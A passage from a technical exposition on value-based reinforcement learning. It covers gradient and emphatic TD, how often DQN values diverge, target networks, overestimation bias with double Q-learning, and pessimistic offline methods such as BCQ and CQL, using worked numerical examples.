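Gradient TD methods supply the fixed objective that the semi-gradient lacks, usually the squared projected Bellman error, and descend on its true gradient. With a single feature φ and a TD error δ, one such method, TD with gradient correction, keeps a second weight h and makes two updates for each transition:

h ← h + β[ δ − hφ(s) ] φ(s)

w ← w + η[ δφ(s) − γφ(s′) hφ(s) ]

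The second weight learns to predict the TD error from the current state's feature. The update to w is the usual TD term minus a correction for w's effect on the target.

In the w and 2w example, with γ = 0.9 and updates only at the first state, δ = 0.8w, so h settles at 0.8w. The usual term is 0.8w, and subtracting the correction, 0.9 × 2 × 0.8w = 1.44w, leaves −0.64w. With a step size of 0.1, each update now shrinks w by 6.4% instead of increasing it by 8%.

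For linear functions, these gradient methods converge off-policy if the step sizes are suitable. Like ordinary TD, they use computation per update proportional to the number of weights. The least-squares method LSTD solves for the same fixed point directly and is also fairly robust off-policy, but its computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for large networks. Gradient methods need a second set of weights and a second step size, and they are guaranteed only to reach the fixed point. In the loop between A and B with 80% of updates at A, they converge to −2.

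Gradient TD methods can also be very slow where the fixed point is nearly undefined. When A gets 73% of the updates, the gradient that pulls w towards 54 is about 3,500 times weaker than at equal shares. *R-GTD* (2026) adds regularisation to make gradient TD reliable in such cases. On Baird's counterexample, the average final error over 30 runs was 1.58 for GTD2, an established gradient method, and between 0.73 and 0.97 for three settings of R-GTD. A 2017 method by Yu reached 0.74, so R-GTD does not consistently beat older methods.

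### Changing the weighting by emphasis

Emphatic TD methods keep the semi-gradient but correct how updates are weighted. They weight each state by its emphasis, which is its share of the data plus γ times the emphasis that reaches it from preceding states under the policy being valued. A state whose value feeds into many targets therefore receives larger updates.

Suppose again that A gets 80% of the updates in the loop and B gets 20%. The emphasis of A is 0.8 plus 0.9 times that of B, and the emphasis of B is 0.2 plus 0.9 times that of A. Solving these equations gives 5.16 for A and 4.84 for B, so A's effective share falls from 80% to 52%. Learning now converges to w = 1.48, close to the on-policy result of 1.43, and both are well below the best fit.

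A learner has to estimate the emphasis from the agent's path by keeping a running total. At each step it multiplies the total by γ and by an importance-sampling ratio, which is the probability of the action under the policy being valued divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. In Baird's counterexample this ratio is 7 for the solid action and 0 for the dashed one. Three solid actions in a row have a probability of 1/343 and multiply the total by (0.99 × 7)³, or about 333. The estimate is correct on average, but it depends on rare, very large updates, which may cause a learner with a practical step size to fail to learn.

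Capping the ratios reduces this variance, but He, Rowland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* that caps can bring back the original problem. In methods that combine several observed rewards, a small ratio cuts the sequence of rewards short, so the target relies more on bootstrapping. A cap also changes the fixed point.

### Gradient and emphatic ideas in deep networks

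The projection onto a fixed set of features has no direct equivalent for a neural network. The generalised projected Bellman error of 2021 avoids the need for one by using a second learned function to predict the TD error, as h does in the linear case. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, credit this objective with making gradient TD efficient for nonlinear functions, but note that deep reinforcement learning has rarely used such methods. The 2021 work covered only one-step targets, which pass reward information backwards slowly. Elelimy and colleagues extend the objective to blends of longer targets and derive three algorithms, with versions that train from a replay buffer and versions that learn from each transition as it arrives.

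The theory for neural networks is less developed. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) analyses TD with gradient correction for a two-layer network whose output layer learns faster than the layer below. To its authors' knowledge, this is the first convergence analysis of the method for neural networks. The analysis weights states by how often the policy being valued visits them, so it does not cover the off-policy mismatch that causes the divergence in Baird's counterexample.

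He and colleagues take the idea of an excursion from emphatic TD but change the policy whose value the network learns. They imagine an agent that follows the target policy, continuing after each step with probability β, and then returns to the policy that collected the data. A smaller β makes the problem less off-policy and the value easier to estimate. When values are stored in a table, they prove that the backup is a contraction. They also prove that, if the agent makes only one excursion and the target policy is already better than the data-collecting one, acting greedily on the resulting values never makes the policy worse. In simulated control tasks, β gave a smooth trade-off between learning speed and stability, comparable to that from a simpler method that picks one of the two policies at random at every step. However, even a perfect estimate of the learned value would give the return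 of a blend of the two policies.

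## How often deep Q-networks diverge, and what prevents it

The examples so far have a handful of states and at most eight weights, and their inventors designed them to diverge. A DQN combines the same three ingredients, yet it learned to play dozens of Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often the values of such agents diverge.

### 57 games and 336 settings

The team trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games for about 20 million frames each. They varied the number of observed rewards before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network (from 64 to 512 hidden units), the method for sampling transitions from the replay buffer, and the network that supplied the bootstrapped target. This gave 336 settings and, with three runs of each setting per game, about 57,000 runs. The team counted any run with a value estimate beyond ±100, the limit for true values in this setting,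 as soft divergence.

No run diverged without bound, but the test for this was lenient. A run failed only if its numbers overflowed, so one whose values were still climbing at the last frame would have passed. Soft divergence was common. Values frequently grew past a million but typically fell back below 100 later in training, as in the two-state example with the extra parameter u.

How often this happened depended on which copy of the network chose the next action for the target and which copy valued it.

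| Update rule | Chooses the next action | Values that action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Older copy | Current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (the 2015 DQN) | Older copy | Older copy | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current network | Older copy | About 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning reduces the upward bias that comes from taking a maximum, but it bootstraps from the network being trained. Its divergence rate of 33% suggests that the upward bias causes much of the instability in plain Q-learning. Taking the values from an older copy of the network lowers the rate further.

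The number of observed rewards in the target mattered even more. Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs with one-step targets and in 21% with ten-step targets. The overall rate was 61%, which implies about 68% for three-step targets. This agrees with the theory for linear functions.

Prioritised replay makes training more off-policy. It samples each transition from the buffer with a probability proportional to its last TD error raised to a power α, rather than uniformly. With α = 2, a transition with twice the error is sampled four times as often. As α rose, the rate of soft divergence went from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. The team also tried a partial correction that gives frequently sampled transitions smaller updates. Without it, the share of diverging runs was up to 10% higher.

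Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted that larger networks would be more stable because they behave more like a lookup table. With plain Q-learning, however, 53% of runs with the smallest network diverged softly, compared with 67% for larger ones. With double Q-learning, the rate was about 10% at every size. A larger network can represent more functions, but an update at one state can still change its values at others.

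### Unrealistic values and poor scores

Runs whose values stayed below 100 generally scored higher. Runs with one-step targets or heavy prioritisation often had both unrealistic values and poor play. This is a correlation across settings, and a bad update rule could cause both problems separately.

However, some Q-learning runs with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well, which suggests that the inflation roughly preserved the ranking of the actions. The largest networks produced the best scores but, with plain Q-learning, also the most unrealistic values. The best single setting across the 57 games used ten-step targets, a large network, uniform replay and the plain Q-learning target, the update rule that most often led to soft divergence.

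The team acknowledged that 20 million frames are too few to reach the best possible scores, so these results describe early training. They also don't show how accurate the values were in the runs that stayed below 100, since realistic returns are usually much smaller than that.

### Regression towards an older self

Between refreshes of the target network, the older weights w⁻ stay fixed, so training is ordinary regression. If every regression ran to completion, each refresh would complete one backup followed by one projection.

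A target network does not change the fixed points of training, but it can change whether training reaches one. When the online and target networks agree and the expected update is zero, the values satisfy the same projected Bellman equation as they would without a target network.

One weight is enough to show how. Suppose a state with value w leads to a state with value cw, all rewards are 0, and the learner updates only the first of these states. A completed regression would replace w⁻ with Pw⁻, where P = γc. With a learning rate η, each update closes a share η of the remaining gap, so m updates between refreshes multiply the weight by

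P + (1 − η)ᵐ (1 − P)

Training converges to the correct value of 0 if this number lies between −1 and 1. The table gives it for three cases with γ = 0.9.

| Updates between refreshes | Next value 2w, η = 0.1 | Next value −2w, η = 0.1 | Next value −w, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.72 | −1.85 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.24 | −1.14 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.04 | −0.78 |
| 12 | 1.57 | −1.01 | −0.90 |
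| 50 | 1.80 | −1.79 | −0.90 |

With a next value of 2w, the earlier example of divergence, the weight grows at every refresh period.

With a next value of −2w, learning is stable without a target network but diverges if the target network updates only after a long period. The target is −1.8 times the estimate. When the target moves with the weight, small steps towards it bring both to 0. When the target network holds it fixed for a long period, the weight has time to reach −1.8w⁻, so each period reverses the weight's sign and makes it 1.8 times as large.

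When the next value is −w and the learning rate is 1.5, a target network can keep training from diverging. Each update overshoots the target, but the overshoots shrink while the target stays fixed. Training still diverges if the target network is refreshed every three updates, because the regression stops while w is past the target.

### Theorems on periodic and soft updates

Lee (2026) proves in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* that the formula above also holds with matrices in place of the numbers, for Q-learning with any linear features. Because Q-learning takes a maximum over next actions, each greedy policy has its own matrix, and training can switch between matrices whenever the highest-valued action changes. Lee therefore tests the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1, the error shrinks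 to zero from every starting point.

The theorem assumes that no feature is a linear combination of the others, that every state-action pair receives some updates, and that each update uses exact averages instead of samples. The learning rate must also be small enough for regression towards a fixed target to converge. Under these conditions, there are two results:

- If backing up and projecting with completed regressions passes the test, so does every sufficiently long refresh period.
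- If ordinary Q-learning without a target network passes, so does a period of one update.

The theorem guarantees nothing for periods between the two extremes. These can fail even when both extremes pass, and the period of three fails although one extreme passes. Failing the test also does not prove that training will diverge, because training may never go through the worst sequence of policies.

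DQNs probably belong to this uncertain middle range. In the 2018 experiments, the program refreshed the target network every 2,500 agent steps and trained on one batch of 32 transitions every four steps. The 625 updates between refreshes used at most 20,000 transitions, or 2% of a full buffer. The regression could hardly finish before the next refresh.

Many later agents use soft updates, in which the older copy moves a small fraction β of the way towards the current weights at every step. Lee shows that if completed regressions pass the test, soft updates converge for every sufficiently small β above zero. For β near 1, the stability of ordinary Q-learning guarantees convergence only if the older copy moves after the current network's update, because otherwise the target lags one step behind even at β = 1.

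Target networks also slow learning when they are unnecessary. For values in a table, Lee finds that each refresh cycle of m updates with step size η multiplies the worst-case error by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)ᵐ. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and every entry updated at each step, halving the error takes about 700 updates without a target network and about 3,500 with a refresh every 50 updates.

*Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, averages the effect of all refresh periods, with weights that shrink geometrically as the period grows. This replaces the choice of a period with one continuous setting. The method solves the same projected Bellman equation, and its guarantees again hold near the two extremes. The analysis assumes that this equation has exactly one solution, but that assumption can fail when actions are chosen using the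 values.

### Adding a penalty on the weights

Yang, Lim and Lee (2026), in *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning*, combine a target network with a penalty on large weights. Each regression minimises the usual squared error plus a multiple of the squared weights. The penalty pulls every fit towards zero. If it is strong enough, computing the targets and then fitting them becomes a contraction, even when the update weighting would otherwise cause divergence. Their proof covers linear features. It bounds the number of samples needed to get within a given distance of the solution, both for independent samples and for data from a single trajectory. They note that earlier guarantees for linear features required either confining the weights to a fixed region or cutting off large values, and that the latter gave convergence only to a region instead of a point.

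They tested the combination on a task with two states, two actions and two weights, in which the projected Bellman equation has no solution. Adding a penalty of 0.01 gives the modified equation exactly one solution. Without a target network, the penalised updates circled this solution indefinitely. They converged to it when each regression was run to completion before the target network was refreshed. The same difference appeared when learning from samples, although noise kept the converging version close to the solution rather than exactly at it.

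The penalty changes the equation's solution, and a penalty large enough to guarantee a unique solution can make the learned values much less accurate. According to Yang and colleagues, a penalty above 2 ensures a unique solution if the features are suitably scaled. In the loop between A and B, with equal updates and features rescaled to 0.5 and 1, a penalty of 2 gives learned values of about 0.11 and 0.23, while the true values are 4.74 and 5.26. Yang and colleagues use a much weaker penalty of 0.01 in their experiment, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

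### Normalising the network instead

Some recent agents do without a target network. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses a penalty on the weights and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, separately for each input, to mean 0 and variance 1.

Normalisation removes a cause of the runaway growth in the w and 2w example, where the next state's feature is twice as long as the present state's. It gives the activation vector the same length for every input. If the output layer is linear and the learner updates only that layer's weights, a step that raises the estimate by 1 can raise the next state's value by at most 1, and the discounted target by at most γ. The TD error on that transition therefore shrinks. This argument covers only one transition and one layer, so updates on other transitions can still push a value the wrong way, and the lower layers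 also change.

The 2024 paper uses its analysis to justify PQN, a version of Q-learning with no target network and no large replay buffer. On Atari, PQN ran 50 times faster than a traditional DQN setup and saved 26 gigabytes of memory, and the paper reports that it did not need more experience to learn. The DQN setup plays one game at a time on a CPU while the network trains on a GPU, whereas PQN plays many copies of the game in parallel. These figures measure efficiency, not the accuracy of the values. Dropping the large buffer also means that the data come from recent policies, which makes training less off-policy, so normalisation may not be the only reason training is stable.

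This only appears to conflict with Yang and colleagues, who concluded that a penalty without periodic targets is not enough. Their features were fixed and unnormalised, and the longest feature vector in their example is about seven times as long as the shortest. In their setting too, a strong enough penalty makes the updates converge without a target network, at least for independent samples.

### Predicting a bin instead of a number

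Another remedy changes the loss from regression to classification. A DQN normally learns values by regression, in which the gradient on the network's output grows with the TD error. With classification, the designer divides the range of possible returns into bins, such as every whole number from −100 to 100, and the network outputs a probability for each. The learned value is the average of the bins weighted by these probabilities. A target of 7.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on bin 7 and 0.3 on bin 8, and training uses the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers.

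With this loss, the gradient at each output is the difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, however wrong the value is. A single extreme target therefore does less damage to the shared weights. The learned value also cannot leave the range of the bins, which rules out soft divergence as defined in the 2018 experiment.

Limiting the range doesn't make the values correct. Suppose the learner in the w and 2w example caps every value at 100 and starts from a positive weight. The next state's value grows to 100 and stays there, and the updated state settles at 0.9 × 100 = 90, although both true values are 0. With such a cap, values that stay at or below 100 are no longer evidence that learning is healthy. The designer must also know the scale of the returns beforehand, because the bins can't correctly represent a return outside their range.

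### Small errors over long tasks

Even if values stay in a plausible range, small errors can build up over a long task. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, argue that this limits how far Q-learning can improve with more data. They trained agents offline, from a fixed record of past behaviour, on simulated robot tasks such as moving eight cubes one after another or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Their largest datasets held a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size.

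None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and on some tasks performance stopped improving well below a perfect success rate. A network with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times larger than the original, helped on some tasks but did not master them. The team also varied the learning rate, batch size, architecture and target network update rate, but none of these changes substantially improved performance across the tasks.

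To find the cause, they built a combination lock, a row of states where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discounting. They compared a one-step DQN with a 64-step DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. Both have the same optimal values, but the 64-step version needs 1/64 as many bootstraps to pass value back along the row. As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's performance dropped faster than the 64-step version's. Its values were also much less accurate, although the two versions had similar TD errors.

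The evidence from the robot tasks is more mixed. All four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes, including one that imitates the recorded behaviour without learning values, so errors from bootstrapping can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the policy, which has to learn a complicated mapping from states to actions when the goal is far away. On the maze task, the best of the four methods did not use TD learning, as their account predicts.

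Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, turn the accumulation into a formula. As with the Bellman errors of a fixed policy, the value error at a state is the sum of all later one-step errors. If these errors behave like independent random noise with mean zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error at the start of a task with H steps is

√(H × L)

where L is the mean squared TD error. With 1,000 steps and L = 0.01, each step is off by about 0.1 and the first value by about 3.2. Quadrupling the length of the task doubles the error at the start, even if the training loss stays the same. A discount factor below 1 stops this growth at a horizon of around 1/(1 − γ).

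In Q-learning, errors are unlikely to average to zero, because taking the maximum tends to push them upwards. If every one-step error in this example were +0.1, the first value would be too high by 100.

Collecting n rewards before bootstrapping reduces the number of errors in the sum, but the recorded rewards come from recorded actions, which may be worse than those of the policy being valued. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects:

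(typical error)² ≈ (H/n) L + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

Here A is the average return that a recorded action loses compared with the target policy. Suppose L stays at 0.01 and n is 10. If recorded actions lose 0.001 each on average, the typical error at the start falls from 3.2 to 1.3. If they lose 0.01 each, it rises to 9.1 instead. The losses from suboptimal actions always have the same sign, so they do not average out.

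This explains why ten-step targets can help on one dataset and hurt on another. On Park and colleagues' combination lock, the data for the 64-step method contained segments of correct actions, which favours long targets. Multi-step targets also substantially improved how performance grew with more data in their robot experiments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such gains have a limit in principle. It shows that when the learning objective covers only fixed-length segments, an optimal and a suboptimal policy can look identical, even in a simple deterministic task with unlimited data. For example, two routes may earn the same rewards for ten steps and differ only at the twentieth. A ten-step objective can distinguish them only if something else, such as an accurate estimate at the end of the segment, reflects the later difference.

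Xu and colleagues try to choose the length of each target automatically. Their method, HQL, extends a target through a recorded action only if the network's value for that action is at least as high as its value for the best of several actions sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Otherwise it bootstraps at once. On a combination lock where they knew the exact values, HQL had the lowest value error across task lengths. One-step learning accumulated errors, and fixed multi-step targets failed when the data included poor actions. Most of HQL's targets covered only one or a few steps, so its advantage came from choosing which targets to extend.

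However, the choice depends on the network's own values, so if the network overvalues a poor recorded action, HQL follows that action and includes its loss in the target. HQL also outperformed one-step, multi-step and other long-horizon methods on simulated robot tasks, but this does not show how close the agents' values were to the true returns.

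## Overestimation from taking the maximum

Q-learning's one-step targets tend to be too high because each uses the highest of several estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. Unlike the deadly triad, this overestimation bias can occur without function approximation or off-policy data, so it also affects values stored in a table.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

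Suppose a state offers two actions, both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. The higher estimate is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 1. It therefore averages 0.5, although the best action is worth 0.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated this bias for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, m random points divide an interval into m + 1 equal gaps. The interval here has length 2ε, so the highest error lies on average 2ε/(m + 1) below the top, at ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). Discounting multiplies this by γ, so the average target is too high by

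γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so m = 18. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bias is 0.99 × 17/19, or about 0.89 per backup. Bootstrapping spreads this bias to earlier states, because the inflated value becomes part of the target for the state before. If the same bias recurs at every later step, the total is 0.89/(1 − 0.99), or about 89, close to the limit of 100 for returns with clipped rewards.

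This is the largest bias possible under these assumptions. The bias falls to zero when the best action's value is so far above the others that the errors cannot change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias near the maximum in navigation tasks, where many moves lead to places of similar value, and a small one in games, where few moves are good.

The bias can also mislead the agent. When the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the agent finds its way because values rise slightly with each step towards the goal. The last move is worth 1 and the move before it should be worth γ. With the full bias, the earlier move gets a value of γ(1 + c), where c = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). If this is above 1, the earlier state gets a higher value than the one next to the goal. With five actions and ε = 0.1, that happens for any γ above about 0.94. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that a 60-step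 path with five actions requires ε below 0.0094, whatever the discount factor, even if only the value at the start of the path is biased.

They tested several kinds of function approximator on a simulated robot with five actions and a reward of 1 at the goal. With the best one, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, the highest discount factor in the comparison. With one of the neural networks, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be greater than 1.

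The errors need not be random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that if m actions are equally good, and their estimates are right on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The source of the errors doesn't matter. In one demonstration, the paper fitted polynomials to exact true values at a few states, separately for each of ten equally good actions. A more flexible polynomial matched every given value but was less accurate in between, so the maximum was further above the truth. A larger network may therefore have more overestimation bias. (Delusional bias is a different error, which comes from a limited policy class and can occur without noise.)

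### A losing bet worth $22

In tabular Q-learning, overestimation fades as data accumulate because the values converge to Q*, but it can last a long time. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) shows that if the starting errors average zero, the expected error never falls below zero afterwards. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that in a simple task with k noisy actions, the bias after n episodes is at least of order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Running 100 times as many episodes reduces this bound only tenfold.

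*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave the table for a reward of $0. Each bet led back to the same state, and γ was 0.95. The correct value of a typical bet is −$0.053, because the best plan afterwards is to leave. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent that chose the highest-valued action would never leave.

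By then the agent had seen enough spins to average out most of the noise. The values stayed high because of bootstrapping and a learning rate of 1/n at the nth update. When all the bets share the same error, each new target contains 95% of it, and at this learning rate more than half of an early error survives 100,000 updates. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced the values to about $9.60, still far too high.

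### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

The maximum does two jobs with the same numbers. It chooses the action that looks best and also supplies that action's value, so an error that wins the choice also enters the target. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning separates the two jobs by keeping two tables, A and B:

1. After each transition, pick one of the tables at random to update.
2. If it is A, find the action a* with the highest value in A at the next state s′.
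3. Look up the value of a* in B, and use r + γB(s′, a*) as the target for A.
4. If it is B, do the same with the tables exchanged.

The agent can still use both tables to choose its moves, for instance by averaging them. Because A and B learn from different transitions, an error that makes A's estimate of an action too high does not also raise B's. If each table's estimates are right on average, B's estimate for the action A chose is also right on average. But that action may not be the best one, so the result can be too low. The table shows both effects for two actions whose estimates are each 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability.

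| True values of the two actions | Highest true value | Average of the single maximum | Average of the double estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In the second row, A picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.75. Van Hasselt proved that, on average, the double estimate is never too high and is too low whenever an inferior action might be chosen. He also proved that double Q-learning with tables converges to Q* under conditions like those for Q-learning. In roulette, it approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not underestimate them significantly.

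In 2015, van Hasselt and two colleagues at DeepMind adapted the idea to DQN. A DQN already has two sets of weights, so Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and the target network to value it:

r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w); w⁻)

Argmax stands for the action with the highest value. The original DQN uses w⁻ both to choose that action and to estimate its value. The change adds almost no computation, but it separates the two jobs only partly, because w⁻ is an earlier version of w. Immediately after each refresh, w and w⁻ are identical and the rule becomes ordinary Q-learning again. For this reason, a tuned version of Double DQN refreshed its target network a third as often.

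### Predicted and achieved returns on Atari

To measure overestimation, van Hasselt and his colleagues trained both agents for 200 million frames per game. At regular intervals, they averaged the highest action value the agent had learned for each state over 125,000 steps of play. After training, they ran the best policies and computed the discounted return actually collected from each visited state. If an agent's value estimates were unbiased, their average would match the average return.

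DQN's values were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. Double DQN's values were much closer to the achieved returns in the examples the paper plots. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, DQN's scores fell as its values rose sharply, while Double DQN was much more stable. The paper attributes DQN's instability to overestimation. The two agents differ only in which network chooses the next action, so the comparison supports that explanation. The lower rate of soft divergence found for double Q-learning in the 2018 experiments is also consistent with overestimation causing the instability.

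With the settings that Mnih and colleagues had tuned for DQN, Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The score rose from 70% to 180% in *Asterix* but fell from 63% to 21% in *Centipede*. In *Pong*, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its values.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, all but *Montezuma's Revenge*. They compared each predicted value with the discounted return that followed it. Their agent, DDQL, is closer to the 2010 Double Q-learning algorithm than Double DQN is. It trains two sets of outputs on top of shared layers, using separate random batches, and each set takes the value of its chosen action from an older copy of the other. DDQL overestimated less than Double DQN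 in 42 of the 57 games, and its average score over the middle half of the results was 31% higher.

Further separating the estimates reduced overestimation but did not keep raising scores. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set of values its own network, the values often became too low, and the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving the two networks separate replay buffers lowered the values further and made the agent play substantially worse. A method for reducing bias also changes how much data each network sees and how well it generalises, so reducing bias does not necessarily raise the score.

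Underestimation can also be harmful. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of N estimates for each action before maximising, which moves the bias from too high at N = 1 towards too low as N grows. The paper tested the effect of this bias on a task with a region of very noisy rewards. Overestimation helped when the region was good on average, because it drew the agent in to explore, while underestimation helped when the region was bad by keeping the agent away.

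### Errors that no reward corrects

An agent that keeps playing also tends to correct its overestimates, because it tries the actions it overvalues and the rewards that follow lower the estimates. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot try new actions. If the maximum in the target picks an action that is not in the dataset, the estimate for that action may be wrong by any amount, and no later reward will correct it.

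Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error. They also attributed it to datasets with too few samples of random transitions and to update weighting that does not match the current policy. For values stored in a table, they proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different task. In that task, transitions occur as often as in the data, and any untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate.

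In the earlier room with two levers, suppose the dataset contains entries and right pulls but no left pulls. If the left lever's initial value is 0, entering ends up with a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the initial value is 20, entering ends up at 18. The optimal value is 9. The recorded rewards are the same in both cases, so the data do not determine the value learned for entering, as with the missing transition earlier.

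Double Q-learning helps little here. It relies on the second estimate being right on average for whichever action the first estimate ranks highest, and there is no reason to expect that for the left lever when neither network has been trained on it.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the simulated Hopper robot with DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions in which a second network learns to pick high-valued actions. In one experiment, two DDPG agents trained simultaneously on the same transitions, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial, and its values diverged while the controlling agent's stayed stable. In another experiment, an agent trained on an expert's data soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, because it overvalued them, and failed to learn.

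*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar gap on Atari, where existing algorithms trained on data from a single partly trained policy scored below both an ordinary DQN and the policy that collected the data.

### Staying near the data, or lowering other values

Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the maximum to actions similar to those in the dataset. A generative model learns which actions the dataset contains in states like s′ and proposes several of them. Another network adjusts each proposal slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. They proved that, when values are stored in a table and the environment has no randomness, the restricted form of Q-learning does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, from any state in the dataset. In the 2019 Atari comparison, a version of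 BCQ for discrete actions did best.

Another remedy, usually called pessimism, leaves all actions available but lowers the values of those with little support in the data. In its basic form, the learner subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) that is large where data are scarce. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the resulting guarantee requires data only on the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit.

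Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to lower values without estimating uncertainty. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the usual squared TD error:

α ( average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions )

Minimising this term pushes down the values of actions that the policy prefers and pushes up those of actions in the data. In a table, the value of each action settles at

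Q(s, a) = target − α ( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 )

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action and β(a|s) is the action's share of the data in that state.

Suppose 20% of the recorded pulls in the lever room are left pulls, the policy always pulls left, and α = 1. The left lever's estimated value is 10 − (1/0.2 − 1) = 6, which is 4 too low, and the right lever's is 4 − (0 − 1) = 5, which is 1 too high. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can happen, and guarantee only that the average estimated value under the policy does not exceed its true return. This guarantee holds for any positive α if the backups use exact averages. With a finite dataset, α must be large enough to outweigh sampling error. The proof also assumes that every action appears in the data at least occasionally.

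A larger α can change what the agent does. With α = 2, if the policy always pulled left, the learned values would be 2 for the left lever and 6 for the right. The policy and the values balance when the policy pulls left 68% of the time, and both levers then have a learned value of 5.2. The policy's true average return is 8.08, while the best possible return is 10.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL did worse on simulated robot tasks when more of the dataset came from random rather than expert behaviour. Good actions are rare in such data, so CQL penalises the policy for preferring them.

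Newer methods mostly refine these ideas. *SMAC* (2026) sorts most offline methods into those that train the policy to stay close to the data, those that restrict the actions used in the target, and those that use pessimism. HQL, from the previous section, belongs to the second group. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds targets from actions with lower uncertainty. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for agents that predict the whole distribution of returns, a standard pessimistic loss lowers all of that distribution uniformly. This work focuses on where to be pessimistic and by how much, since overestimation returns without some restriction or penalty.

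### What a pessimistic value is a value of

The left lever returns 10 every time, so its value of 6 is not an estimate of its return. With exact averages, a CQL value is the policy's expected return in an altered task, where α(π/β − 1) is subtracted from each action's reward. This raises the reward for actions that the policy takes less often than the data do. Subtracting a penalty Γ also gives the expected return in an altered task, where each action's reward is reduced by Γ. BCQ's values are closer to ordinary ones. If the dataset has no left pulls, BCQ's value for entering the room would ideally be 3.6, the true return of the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

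A pessimistic value can also be read as a lower limit on the real return. An estimate of 6 is then correct, because the policy earns at least that much, but so is an estimate of −1,000. A lower limit is useful only if it is close enough to the return to rank the actions properly.

These values still depend on reward. If the left lever paid 20 instead of 10, its learned value with α = 1 would rise from 6 to 16, the same increase as in the true return. But they also depend on how often each action appears in the dataset. If left pulls made up half of the dataset instead of a fifth, the learned value would rise from 6 to 9, even though the lever still paid 10.

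## Missing and multiple fixed points when the values choose the actions

Unlike an offline agent, whose dataset is fixed in advance, a DQN that plays while it learns fills its own replay buffer. Its values determine which actions it takes, and those actions determine how much each state-action pair counts in later updates. The values also determine the next action in every target, because the target takes the maximum over them. For one fixed policy with on-policy data and linear features, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution. When the actions depend on the values, it can have none or several.

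### Three tasks with one real choice

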